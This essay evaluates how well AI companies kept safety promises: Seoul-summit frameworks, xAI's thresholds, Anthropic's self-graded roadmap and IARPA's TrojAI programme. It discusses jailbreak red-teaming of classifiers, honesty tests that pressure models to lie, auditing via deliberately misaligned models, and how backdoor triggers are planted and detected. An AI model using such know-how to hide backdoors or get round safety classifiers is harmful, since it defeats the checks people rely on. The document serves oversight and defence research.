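Outsiders counted between six and twelve of the safety frameworks promised at the Seoul summit, though they were looking at nearly the same documents. Checking whether a company has published a document should be much easier than scoring Anthropic's interpretability goal, which is hard to score because nobody knows how many problems a model has.

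### Who published in time

The sixteen companies that signed on 21 May 2024 promised to publish a framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to the text archived by AGORA. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies, 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia, joined later. The British government added later signatories to its official list only three days before the summit, so holding all four to the same deadline may be harsh.

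The table is a new count that runs through December 2025. The dates come from the companies' own documents where possible and otherwise from METR's index.

| Company | First framework | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Met |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Met |
| Google | 17 May 2024 | Met |
| Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft | By about 9 February 2025 | Met |
| Amazon | About 9 February 2025 | Met |
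| xAI | Draft dated 10 February 2025 | Partly met |
| IBM, Samsung | Only a related document | Missed |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None | Missed |
| Magic (joined later) | By autumn 2024 | Met |
| Nvidia (joined later) | By March 2025, after xAI's draft | Met late |
| 01.AI, Minimax (joined later) | None | Missed |

Some of these dates are inferred from METR's list, which seems to be in order of publication. Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere and Microsoft all come before Amazon, and the file name of Amazon's framework appears to include the date 9 February. IBM summarised its existing AI governance but did not write a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

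Nine of the original sixteen companies (56%) met the deadline with a finished framework, or ten (63%) if xAI's draft counts. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before they signed, Google by only four days. The Seoul promise could therefore have led to at most six of the nine frameworks, and some of those six companies might have written one anyway.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reached a lower total because it also judged the frameworks' contents. It said in a press release, carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), that ten of the sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise. Six received an F, and Anthropic's B- was the best grade. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, summarised the same results in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), with six companies fully meeting the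 commitments, four partly meeting them and six falling short. The last six are presumably the six with no proper framework, and the four probably include Meta and xAI, which the Midas Project named among the failures.

METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, including Magic and Nvidia, and treated late publication the same as on-time publication. In December 2025, its index listed Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, among the companies without a framework. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had credited the company with publishing one. The two organizations may have disagreed about what counts as a framework.

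One copy of xAI's draft is dated 10 February and another is dated 20 February. METR's March 2025 comparison linked to the later copy, so anyone who relied on that link would conclude that xAI had published nothing until after the summit.

### What the frameworks contain

The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* welcomed the Seoul promise but complained that people paid almost no attention to what such documents contained or whether companies followed them. The promise was fairly demanding, since it included a provision that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a company's thresholds.

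METR searched the twelve frameworks for nine common elements in March 2025 and again in December 2025. Seven of the nine elements directly concern thresholds, tests and protections.

| Element | March | December | Companies without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Protections for deployed models | 11 | 12 | None |
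| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| When and how often to test | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Only six frameworks had all nine elements in December: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The other five already had all nine in March, but Meta's did not yet cover the timing of tests. A plan for updating the framework was the only element that all twelve companies had included by March.

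Cohere met the deadline, but its framework lacked most of these elements. It deals mainly with risks to the company's business customers, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination, whereas the promise was about severe risks. A stricter scorer could reasonably move Cohere from "met" to "partly met".

METR recorded only whether an element was present, not its quality. In March it credited xAI with capability thresholds, although xAI (2025) had written most of them as "X%" and left the real numbers for a later version, so nobody could have told whether a model had crossed them. The Midas Project found thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published that December, reviewers praised Meta as the only company to define its thresholds by real-world outcomes, but thought it had set the trigger for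 protections too high.

### Google DeepMind's early 2025 aim

Some frameworks contain their own dated goals. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its first framework on 17 May 2024, it wrote, "We aim to have this initial framework fully implemented by early 2025."

*Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that the company planned to retest a model whenever the computing power used to train it had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. A list of test dates would have shown whether it was doing so. But a critical forum post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, observed that the document described several levels of protection without tying them to test results. The document often used the word "aim" and never used "commit". A company could fully implement such a framework without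 being obliged to protect any particular model.

Google DeepMind published a second version of its safety framework on 4 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). It replaced the first version just as the company was supposed to have finished implementing it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute still described the extent of implementation as "not clear". The early 2025 aim is untestable because the company never defined "fully implemented" in a way outsiders could check.

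Google DeepMind (2025) revised the framework again that September and added a new kind of capability level in April 2026, so a new version has appeared every seven to nine months. Later versions make it even harder to go back and settle the question, so anyone scoring a promise about one version has to do it quickly.

### xAI's missing final version

xAI's draft of 10 February 2025 applied only to future models that were not yet in development. The company planned to release an updated version "within three months", which made it due on 10 May. The Midas Project noticed when the day passed without one, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported.

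xAI published the new version on 20 August, 102 days late. Counting from the copy dated 20 February, it was still 92 days late. The verdict is "met late", since xAI had promised only an update and not any particular content.

The delay matters less than what happened to the thresholds. The draft had suggested some numbers as examples, and existing models already exceeded several of them:

- On a test of practical virology, the example limit was 15%. The best language models had scored 35.4% in January 2025.
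- On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the example limit was 65%, and GPT-4 had scored 82.2%.
- On a set of professional hacking challenges, the example limit was 30%, and the leading model had scored 35%.

The August version still lists these three tests but sets no limit on any of them. Instead, xAI requires its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This is a real threshold, unlike "X%", but it limits how often a model answers rather than what it can do. xAI also doesn't say whether the questions include jailbreak attempts, which a determined attacker would use.

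The other threshold concerns honesty. xAI will deploy a model if it lies less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie. xAI had given the same figure as an example in February, so the standard did not become stricter in the extra six months.

A legal deadline may have worked better than one xAI set for itself. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and xAI (2025) dated its next version 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect. This is weak evidence, since it is only one case and xAI already had an earlier version to build on.

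### Anthropic's tests and its next safety level

Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models at least every three months. When Anthropic replaced that policy in October 2024, it reviewed how well it had complied and admitted to three lapses, in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that archives company terms:

- It had finished its most recent tests three days late.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
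- In one subject, it had not designed its tests to establish the promised safety buffer.

Only the first of these concerns a date, and it is by far the least important, because three days would hardly ever change a decision about a model. Without the missing techniques, a test could make a dangerous model look safe. One of them, called best-of-N, gives the model several attempts and keeps the best answer. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of single attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one success 65% of the time. An attacker can keep trying, so a test that allows only one attempt may badly underestimate the risk.

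Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, because no outsider could have found it by checking whether test results existed. The deadline for that round counts as "met late". Anthropic then lengthened the promised interval to six months.

Anthropic also promised early on to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below, but it gave no calendar date. The tests for ASL-4 were due before the company trained its first ASL-3 model, but it withdrew the promise in March 2025.

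By then Anthropic had defined at least one threshold above ASL-3. METR's comparison from that month quotes it as the point at which a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Describing a dangerous ability is much easier than designing a test for it or the protections that should follow. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic said it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It replaced the higher levels with a general recommendation that developers make a strong argument that a model is safe.

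The verdict is therefore "restated" for March 2025 and "retired" for February 2026. Anthropic probably also missed the original promise, but that depends on when it began training its first ASL-3 model and which internal tests it had by then.

### The White House promises

Unlike the Seoul promise, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House had no deadlines. Seven companies made eight commitments in July 2023, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

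*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, for a total of 480 judgements. The questions covered the eight commitments and kept their original wording wherever possible. A company scored 1 on a question if documents it had released by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

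The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company left its models unprotected. Companies have good reasons to keep some details of their security secret, and some of the signatories develop few models of their own. But the result shows that the public can't check this commitment, which is a problem in itself.

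The promises had no due date, so the researchers had to choose a cutoff date. By the end of 2024, the first seven companies had had 17 months to act, but Apple only five. This may partly explain Apple's low score, and Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories tended to score higher. If each promise had been due a year after signing, Apple's would not yet have been due and would not have counted.

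Without a date, a company also never has to admit failure. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let the British government test their models before release. Politico reported in late April 2024, as Computer Weekly noted, that three of them had yet to do so. The agreement set no deadline, so each of the three could still say that access was coming.

Companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams and to "advance" safety research, and a company could claim to have done either after very little work. The July 2023 version also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so, read literally, it required nothing of a signatory that never built such a model. For companies that joined in September, the White House changed the commitments to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

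Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state their goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest a public report, perhaps six months after signing. The Seoul promise came closer to meeting these recommendations, because publishing the framework was part of the evidence.

### Whether the testing was good enough

Counting published frameworks can show that a company has done nothing, but it is a less reliable way to identify companies that do well on safety. Mistral signed in Seoul but had published no framework by METR's December 2025 count, and in July 2026 it came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). xAI had published several versions of its framework by then and also received a failing grade.

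Asking companies whether they follow their frameworks doesn't solve the problem. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute described both Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks as "substantially implemented", based on the companies' survey answers. Eight months later Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the index, a C+, and xAI had failed. The grades cover much more than the frameworks, so they don't prove xAI's answer wrong, but the survey couldn't distinguish between the two companies.

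A company can also weaken a framework after getting credit for publishing it. The reviewers for the July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All four still count as having met the Seoul deadline. The Seoul promise allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why, but it also required them to hold back a model in the extreme case.

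To judge whether a company tested a model adequately before release, outsiders need evidence of which version it tested and when, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how the results compared with a threshold set beforehand. By December 2025 more companies were running such tests and inviting outsiders to take part, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered the tests narrow and their validity weak, and called the external reviews "far from independent". If the company chooses the reviewer and decides what the reviewer may see, a published review may reveal little more than the company's own report.

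## A company grading its own roadmap

Anthropic published its Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026, when it dropped its general pledge to pause, and has graded its own results ever since. By late October 2026 it had set twelve goals and closed seven, marking six completed and one retired. It met five of the seven as they were first worded and dated.

### How the roadmap works

The goals cover security, protection against misuse, alignment and policy. Each has a target date, and for some Anthropic also states how confident it is. None is binding, and Anthropic warns that the list is subject to change. But it promises to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". Anthropic may still change a goal because it has learned something, and an outsider will often find it hard to tell whether that was the reason or whether Anthropic was failing to meet the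 goal.

When Anthropic completes a goal or changes it significantly, it moves the old version to an archive, with the original wording, date and confidence. It also keeps a log of changes, which had twelve entries by 19 October. This is nearly as good as Brooks's unedited table, because anyone can score the first version of a goal even after Anthropic has replaced it.

The log even covers a typing error. From May to July, the list of goals gave 15 September as the date for one security study, while the log on the same page gave 30 September. Anthropic corrected the list on 29 July and finished the study on 30 September. A reader who had saved only the uncorrected list would have thought the study was 15 days late.

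### The seven closed goals

The first five columns come from Anthropic's archive. The last column rates each goal by its original wording and date, using the eight verdicts and accepting Anthropic's account of the facts.

| Goal | First date | Later change | Confidence | Anthropic's status | Independent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | High | Completed by 2 April | Met, give or take a day |
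| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | High | Completed 29 March | Met |
| List the components and costs of working under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | None given | "Broadly achieved" 30 September | Restated, original missed |
| Build a prototype that ties outputs to specific model weights | 30 September 2026 | None | None given | Achieved 30 September | Met |
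| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | None | None given | Fulfilled as of 8 July | Met |
| Keep the constitution current and assess models against it | 1 October 2026 | Reworded 10 July | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired 19 October | Retired, original partly met |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as the whole bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | None | Moderate | Completed 6 October | Met early |

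The Advanced AI Framework, the document Anthropic counted as meeting its policy goal, was already public on 10 June, when Constantin (2026) described it in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The goal looks a week late because Anthropic didn't declare it fulfilled until 8 July. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the framework, called it a "roadmap", so the company doesn't seem to have picked a convenient document afterwards.

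A strict scorer could still object that the goal was to manage AI risks "globally", while Anthropic (2026) wrote the framework "primarily with the US federal government in mind". But Anthropic also encourages other governments to adapt it, so "met" seems fair. In October the company turned the framework into a draft bill, which it showed to a few congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, one legal expert found the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing one in the House of Representatives.

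The security study is the only goal whose date Anthropic moved. The study was part of a moonshot project on how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and strict physical controls. On 5 May, ten days before the study was due, Anthropic postponed it by 138 days and moved the resources to more general security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It had also begun to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

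By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and tested how much they slowed its work, which was more than the inventory it had promised. It now plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". But it had not focused on physical security, another part of the wider project.

Anthropic's reason for the delay is plausible, since general improvements protect its models sooner than a study does. But a company without enough staff for two projects can always describe postponing one as a choice, so it is unclear whether the postponement breaks Anthropic's promise about weakening goals.

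The output goal came from the other moonshot project. If attackers secretly altered a model after training, a signature on each output could reveal that it came from the wrong weights. Anthropic's prototype runs on its production systems, and signing all internal traffic has caught one rare, harmless fault. In the same update, Anthropic replaced the term "provable inference" with "inference verification" because there are several ways to get high assurance. The original goal was a technique for "reliably, provably" signing outputs, so a strict grade would depend on how much proof the prototype provides.

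### The goals still open

| Goal | Set | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal on evaluators embedded in AI companies | 19 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
| Automated investigation of attacks that misuse its models | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Central records and AI monitoring of all critical internal AI development | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why there is none | 19 October 2026 | 15 January 2027 |
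| A strong majority of a list of security improvements | February 2026 | 1 July 2027 |

The three February goals still have the dates that thezvi listed when the roadmap came out. Anthropic widened the last goal in October to include the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms. That makes the goal more ambitious, but it also changes what counts as a strong majority, so a scorer should grade the February list separately.

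On 24 November, the latest entry in the log was still from 19 October. Six days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on the subjects of both policy goals. It proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of progress. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes one idea, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor.

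Anthropic could decide that the essay fulfils one or both goals, as it decided about the June framework. But Amodei calls the essay only "an early outline", and the evaluator goal is more specific. The proposal has to cover who pays the evaluators, what access they need and what protects their independence. Anthropic admitted in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had yet set standards for access or settled how to fund the work. If the proposal still leaves out any of the three points on 15 December, the goal should count as "partly met". As of early December, the goal is not yet due.

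Anthropic can hardly fail to meet its goal on the pace of AI, because explaining why it has no proposal would also count. It had some reason for caution. In October the head of its federal affairs team, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, said it was still working out "if or how" to turn these ideas into policy language. But a scorer should record whether Anthropic publishes a proposal or an explanation, because the two differ greatly in value.

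### Red-teaming: a test set in advance

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses before others do. Anthropic wanted an internal red-teaming method that could find jailbreaks of its classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays through its bug bounty. In February it also said how it would test this, by reporting whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty.

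Anthropic ran the bounties between 20 April and 11 September 2026. It then gave its automated system the same eight questions that participants had tried to get answered, against the same three generations of classifiers. Anthropic compared the system with the best human submission on each of the 24 combinations of question and classifier. The system won 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties.

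Luck does not explain this result well. The 24 comparisons are not independent, because an attack that defeats one classifier may well defeat the next. But even if we count only the eight questions, an equally matched system would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming out ahead on all eight.

The comparison doesn't fully settle whether the system met the "aggregate" part of the goal, though. Beating the best submission on every question is demanding, but it doesn't show that the system found as many different jailbreaks as hundreds of people did. If participants found 30 ways past a classifier and the system found one better way, Anthropic would still need the participants to find the others. Anthropic fixed the general test when it set the goal, but chose the pair-by-pair scoring later.

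A strict scorer would also care that the goal was about classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, while the reported results cover only biological ones, and that Anthropic closed the goal without publishing the full comparison. Anthropic plans a longer blog post, but it doesn't explain in the update how it ranked the submissions or whether the system had learned from earlier human jailbreaks.

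Still, this is the best result on the roadmap. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in meeting this goal and finished 87 days early. The verdict is "met early", based on the company's own account. Outsiders could confirm this if Anthropic published the comparison.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The red-teaming goal could not have revealed this gap, because it measured how strong the filters were, not where Anthropic used them.

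### Alignment: a goal retired after its date

Anthropic's constitution is a public document describing how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The alignment goal, due by 1 October 2026, was to keep this document current and check models against it. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after that date, with an account of what it had done.

| Part of the goal | Confidence | Anthropic's account in October | Verdict on the part |
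|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution current | Moderate | Done | Met |
| Check a representative sample of training data against it | Moderate | Ran the check at first, then stopped running it routinely | Partly met |
| Assess models' alignment and publish the findings | High | Done for all assessed models | Met |
| Use interpretability to learn more than behavioural tests show | Moderate | Interpretability evidence in all recent system cards | Probably met |
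| Thoroughly red-team the arguments that models are aligned | High | Done, but less extensively than intended | Partly met |

In July, Anthropic made the first part easier to meet and called the change a clarification. The original rule gave the company 90 days from an internal update to publish the new version. The new rule starts the 90 days when the company deploys a model trained on that version. If Anthropic changed the internal text on 1 March and deployed the first model trained on it on 1 July, the original rule would require publication by 30 May and the new one by 29 September. The new rule is a restatement, though it makes sense, since the public mainly needs to know what the models in use were trained to do.

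Anthropic stopped the data check because it "surfaced nothing beyond what our existing review processes were already catching". The check flagged nothing when the company later reran it on a sample. Either the training data contained no serious conflicts with the constitution that the other reviews had missed, or the check was too weak to find them. Dropping a check that finds nothing can be sensible, but Anthropic could have found out which explanation was right by planting conflicts in the sample and seeing whether the check caught them, as researchers do with auditing tools.

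The shortfall in red-teaming is more worrying. Anthropic planned to deliberately train misaligned models and test whether its assessments would expose them. Without enough of these tests, nobody knows how far to trust a favorable assessment. Anthropic had warned in February that its exercises so far were limited and that it would need more, yet it expressed high confidence in every part of the assessments that did not depend on interpretability. It has not explained why it did less red-teaming than it intended.

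These tests became more important during the year. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic retired the goal, which as a whole it had partly met by the deadline. The roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment. Anthropic promises to publish more about its thinking and to keep updating the constitution, but it still expects to be auditing alignment systematically by the time AI can automate research, possibly in early 2027.

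### How the rules change the score

Anthropic's record looks perfect or mediocre depending on how the scorer counts the study it postponed, the goal it retired and the goal it finished early.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Latest dates, leaving out the retired goal | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Latest dates, counting the retired goal as not met | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| First wording and dates, all closed goals | 5 of 7 (71%) |
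| First wording and dates, only goals that have fallen due | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| The same, with half a point for the partly met goal | 4.5 of 6 (75%) |

The security study accounts for the whole difference between six of seven and five of seven. Anthropic finished it by 30 September, which met the date set in May but missed the original date of 15 May. A scorer interested in whether the company eventually does the work might count the study as a success, but only the result against the original date is useful to anyone who planned around that date.

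The red-teaming goal was met early, but the count leaves it out because it isn't due until 1 January 2027. Two other goals due that day are still open, and counting only the one already met would make the success rate too high until then. Four of six is therefore the best figure for December 2026, and all three goals should be added to the count in January.

Scoring the goals more strictly, so that only the data-retention report passes, would be too harsh. It would mean failing goals over a possible one-day delay in starting the moonshots, the words "provably" and "globally", and the missing chemical weapons results. None of these points changes what Anthropic mostly set out to do, and counting them all as failures would encourage companies to write vaguer goals.

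### Confidence and the type of goal

Anthropic gave six statements of confidence on the goals it has closed. It had high confidence in three pieces of work. It started the moonshots and wrote the data-retention report, but fell short on the parts of the alignment assessment that did not involve interpretability. It had moderate confidence in the other three. The red-teaming method succeeded, and so did the interpretability work, if Anthropic is right about it, but the combination of updating the constitution and checking the training data fell short.

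Two out of three goals were met at each confidence level, but that is too few cases to tell whether the labels mean anything. With three cases, the 95% interval for a rate of two-thirds runs from 9% to 99%. If "high" stands for 90% and "moderate" for 65%, the Brier score is 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50% on every goal. That score depends on the judgement that the red-teaming of the alignment arguments was not thorough enough to count. If it had counted, the score would have been better, at 0.12. Anthropic gave no confidence level for either of the April goals. It could make the next round more informative by giving percentages for every goal, including those it sets later in the year.

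Anthropic did slightly better on deliverable goals than on outcome goals, which depended on how well a method or a model performed. It met four of the five deliverable goals by their first dates and completed the fifth late. It met one of the two outcome goals and partly met the other. This is the expected pattern, but seven goals are far too few to confirm it. The security study was late because Anthropic chose to do something else first, not because writing an inventory was hard. The harder goals for attack investigations and internal monitoring are due in January.

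### A date Anthropic decided not to set

Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", which reassures them that their information is safe but makes misuse harder to detect. The February goal was to write an internal report on the problem and set new goals based on it. The goal's details allowed Anthropic to announce within six weeks that it would set no new goal, which it did on 5 May. By then it had started a major project to change how it retains data for certain future models. It concluded that another public deadline would not help because "other internal processes" would put enough pressure on staff.

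Anthropic met its deadline for deciding, and the decision is reasonable if the only purpose of a date is to motivate employees. But a public date also lets outsiders know when to expect a result. Anthropic promised to publish its thinking on data retention but didn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether the project is late. The company made this decision on the same day it postponed the security study.

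### What outsiders can check

Anthropic removes some details from the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can read the complete version. This gives the grades some credibility, since a false claim would be obvious to the people who did the work. Anthropic notes that in March it also published a policy that expands how employees can report violations of its safety policy. But an overly generous grade on a non-binding goal may not be a violation.

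Outsiders can establish from the public record what Anthropic promised, when it changed its mind and what it claims to have done. They can read the policy framework and the constitution, but not the data-retention report, and they can't inspect the prototypes or repeat the red-teaming comparison. The redactions are often justified, particularly for jailbreaks, but they make the goals most relevant to security the hardest to verify.

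Anthropic has been willing to admit failures. It volunteered that its alignment red-teaming fell short, and its risk reports have contained worse news than the roadmap. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was impressed that the company disclosed so many mistakes in August, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders can't test that assumption from what the company chose to publish.

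A reviewer with access to the unpublished material could check Anthropic's grades for its own roadmap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February risk report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This access let METR judge claims that other readers have to take on trust. No similar review exists for the roadmap, though reviewing seven closed goals would be a much smaller job than reviewing a risk report.

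Anthropic now has outside evaluators who could check how it grades its roadmap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team has begun to receive "employee-like access" and will publish its risk assessments. According to the company's announcement about Accenture, embedded evaluators can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Their access may still be too limited. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, argues that AI companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect intellectual property. The red-teaming report would be a good place to start, since it already exists and an evaluator could check it without publishing any jailbreaks.

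## American programmes that ran to their end date

Anthropic set the goals on its roadmap, did the work and graded the results itself. At two American agencies, DARPA and IARPA, the agency sets the goal and pays for the research, outside teams carry it out, and a separate group tests what they deliver. DARPA funds research for the military, and IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds it for the intelligence agencies. Each has run an AI programme to its end and published the results. DARPA's was about AI that explains its decisions, and IARPA's, called TrojAI, was about backdoors hidden in AI models.

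### How a fixed-term programme works

IARPA began by posting a draft description of TrojAI on 7 December 2018 and giving industry four weeks to comment, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA* (2018). IARPA lists a briefing for possible bidders on 26 February 2019 and the final call's release on 2 May.

The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) planned for two years of work, though the government could stop after the first. Teams had to deliver software that inspects an AI model and gives the probability that it contains a backdoor. The announcement also specified the measure of accuracy and the type of computer on which an independent team would run the software. Each detector would have 24 hours to check all the test models, or about 14 minutes for each of the 100 models in the first stage.

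TrojAI's test results are stronger evidence than a company's account of its own work, mainly because the researchers could not choose the test models and so could not pick easier ones for a poor detector. The testers also posted the scores on a public leaderboard. But agencies want their programmes to look worthwhile, and the programme manager and research teams co-wrote TrojAI's final report with the testers. The report's test scores therefore deserve more trust than its general claims of success.

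### Two ways to find a backdoor

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The U.S. Army Research Office gives the example of a self-driving car. An attacker adds a few training pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labelled as speed limit signs. The car will then stop at ordinary stop signs but drive past one with a sticky note on it. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because hardly any stop signs have sticky notes.

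Securing the training data would help, but many organisations get finished models from a vendor or a public website and never see the data. IARPA therefore wanted software that could inspect a finished model.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods. One of them, weight analysis, looks for unusual patterns in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers calculate statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, and use them to train a classifier on models known to be clean or poisoned. This is usually fast and doesn't require running the suspect model. But it works less well on large models, where an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes.

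Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give the wrong answer. If adding a coloured patch makes the model read stop signs as speed limit signs, that patch may be the trigger. The search takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful method in the programme's tests, especially on larger models.

A recovered trigger can also show a person what to look for, though it is often a blur. TrojAI researchers built a tool that makes recovered triggers easier to recognise and entered it in a 2024 competition. Survey participants had to identify each trigger from eight options. On the twelve triggers with published results, they were right about 45% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92% for a clownfish to 3% for an apple.

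Both methods persistently raised false alarms on clean models. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to associate the two, and a detector can mistake this accidental weakness, which Reese and colleagues call a "natural Trojan", for a backdoor. Natural Trojans are still worth finding, since an attacker could exploit them too.

### The hidden test models

TrojAI's testers built 19,264 models in 27 datasets and put backdoors in about half of them. They began with image classifiers in June 2020 and later added models that analyse text, find objects in pictures, detect malware or control simulated agents.

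Making a fair test was difficult. If the poisoned models had been worse than the clean ones, a detector could have scored well by picking out the models that performed poorly. So the testers accepted only models that did their ordinary task well. They also put triggers on the wrong kinds of object during training, so that a model had to learn the intended combination of trigger and object. More than 28,000 further models were either surplus or not accurate enough to use.

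Teams sent their software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran it on machines with no internet connection. They could submit a new version about every 12 hours and learn a little about the hidden models from each score, so a team could tune its detector to models it had never seen. To check for this, the testers held back a second set of hidden models in many of the rounds.

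Tuning remained a problem. Detectors worked fairly well across different model designs, but were very sensitive to details of how a model had been trained. Methods that worked on images often failed on text without a lot of extra work. Combining detectors from several teams gave better results than combining those of one team, though the gains did not always carry over to the second hidden set. NIST warns on its leaderboard that a score applies only to the dataset used, not to a detector's performance in general.

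### What the scores mean

The 2019 call measured accuracy with the log score, also known as cross-entropy. If *p* is the probability the detector gives that a model is poisoned, and *y* is 1 for a poisoned model and 0 for a clean one, then

$$\text{log score} = -\left[y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

A lower log score is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of being poisoned scores 2.3 on that model, and one that gives it a 99% chance scores 4.6. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities.

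The testers later switched their main measure to the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Reese and colleagues report both measures for one team's weight-analysis method in seven consecutive rounds.

| Round | Type of model | AUC | Log score |
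|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Five of these results are very good, but the other two show why the choice of measure matters. In round 18 the method ranked models better than chance, yet its log score was worse than if it had answered 50% every time. In round 13 it barely beat that baseline and took 34 hours, while no other round took more than 50 minutes.

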